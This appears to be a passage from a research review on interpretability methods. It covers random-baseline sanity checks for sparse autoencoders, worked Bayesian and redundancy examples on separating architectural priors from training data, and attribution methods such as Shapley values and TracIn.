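Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the patterns of text that activate each feature stayed random. In a third, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity to their starting values had to stay at 0.8 or more (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). They tested these versions mainly on the language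 model Gemma-2-2B.

The third version scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 against their 0.72 on a test of editing one fact about a subject without disturbing others. These close scores are weaker evidence against ordinary autoencoders than they seem, because a direction held to a similarity of 0.8 can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

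The fully random versions did worse on most measures. They explained 58 and 60 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder, and scored about 0.6 on the editing test. But fixed random directions matched the ordinary autoencoder on a test of recognising a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the single best feature. Both scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders, which seems right.

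They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common. In controlled rearing, an altered corpus often makes a phenomenon rare, so an autoencoder could also make the opposite error and miss a feature that the network has.

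### Can prior and data be separated?

The word-sequence models suggest an objection to using retraining experiments to find where features come from. If a network can use indirect evidence only because of its architecture, it may make no sense to ask whether a feature came from the architecture or the data. A small Bayesian example shows how much of this objection is right.

Suppose a learner is choosing between two rules for "the keys to the cabinet are". Rule A makes the verb agree with the main noun, and rule B with the nearest one. Bayes' theorem gives

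odds of A after the data = odds of A before the data × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under rule A than under rule B. Suppose the indirect evidence and the direct evidence each have a ratio of 9. One design starts with a 50 per cent probability for rule A and the other with 10 per cent.

| Data | Design starting at 50% | Design starting at 10% |
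|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| Indirect evidence only | 90% | 50% |
| Indirect and direct evidence | 98.8% | 90% |

Removing the direct evidence lowers the first design's score by about 9 points and the second's by 40, although the evidence is identical. The question of how many of the 98.8 points come from the prior therefore has no answer. To that extent the objection is correct, and a statement like "the feature is 60 per cent innate" is meaningless here.

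But the table also separates the two influences. In both designs, the direct evidence multiplies the odds by 9. An experimenter who varies both the data and the architecture can measure the effect of each and how they interact, which is impossible when training only one design on one altered corpus.

In real networks, the same sentences evidently affect LSTMs and transformers by different amounts. When Patil and colleagues removed sentences like "a sketch of lights doesn't appear", the odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 3.1 in the LSTMs and 1.6 in the transformers. For "only" and "ever", the odds fell more in the transformers. The comparison with the example is loose, because accuracy over many pairs doesn't measure a learner's confidence in a rule. The example's fixed likelihood ratio also leaves out how a network's early learning changes what it can learn from later examples.

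### When two sources are each enough

Redundant evidence can also hide the effect of training data. A corpus could contain two kinds of sentence, either of which can teach a rule. Suppose accuracy is 80 per cent with both kinds, 78 with either one alone, and 20 with neither. Two experimenters who each remove a different kind will each find a loss of 2 points, and both may conclude that their sentences hardly matter, even though removing both kinds lowers accuracy by 60 points.

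The size of the redundancy is the difference between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses:

redundancy = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

In this case it is 60 − 2 − 2, or 56 points. It would be zero if the two kinds contributed independently. Misra and Mahowald found a milder version of this pattern, in which related phrases mattered less when the construction itself was in the corpus. The redundancy was partial, because deleting the construction alone lowered accuracy.

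This is a good reason not to conclude much from removing a single source, but removing sources jointly addresses the problem when there are only a few candidates. Ten candidates have 1,024 possible combinations, which would take 5,120 runs at five seeds each. Researchers can instead remove all the suspected sources, then add each one back on its own. That takes eleven corpora and finds any source that is enough by itself, but it misses sources that work only in combination.

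Another option is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each source adds over every order of adding them. In the example, a source adds 58 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so each gets 30. The shares add up to the full 60 points, but the average hides that either source would have been enough. Experimenters should therefore report the separate scores too.

### What it means to ask where a feature came from

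Some disagreements about where a feature comes from arise because some people ask which data are necessary for it and others ask which are sufficient. Data are necessary if the network fails to form the feature when they are removed and the rest of the corpus is kept. Data are sufficient if adding them to a corpus with no other evidence for the feature makes the network form it. In the example, either kind of sentence would be sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary.

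The remaining question is which data produced the feature in a particular run. Suppose all the sentences of one kind come in the first half of training and the network has learned the rule by the end of that half. It learned the rule from the first kind, even though it would have learned it later from the second. Removing the first kind and testing only the final network would miss this, but testing at checkpoints would show the rule appearing late. The deletions by Chen and colleagues fit this description because they only delayed the induction heads.

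We therefore can't infer the origin of a feature in the reference model directly from a filtered model. Misra and Mahowald's models reached 47 per cent accuracy after training on a corpus without the construction, so that corpus was enough for this level of accuracy. But the reference models were trained on both the construction and the related phrases, and could have learned even that much mainly from the construction.

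One way to investigate is to follow the reference run itself. If θₜ is the set of weights after t updates and M is the measure, the total change is the sum of the changes at each step:

M(θ_T) − M(θ₀) = Σₜ [M(θₜ₊₁) − M(θₜ)]

Each term belongs to one batch of data. In 2020, Garima Pruthi and colleagues proposed TracIn, a method that uses gradients to divide such changes among individual training examples. It describes the run that took place, whereas retraining shows what would have happened with different data. It can still miss the effect of preparatory updates. An update that builds a previous-token head may leave the copying score unchanged until a later head can use it, and the later batches would then be credited with a change that partly depended on the earlier ones.
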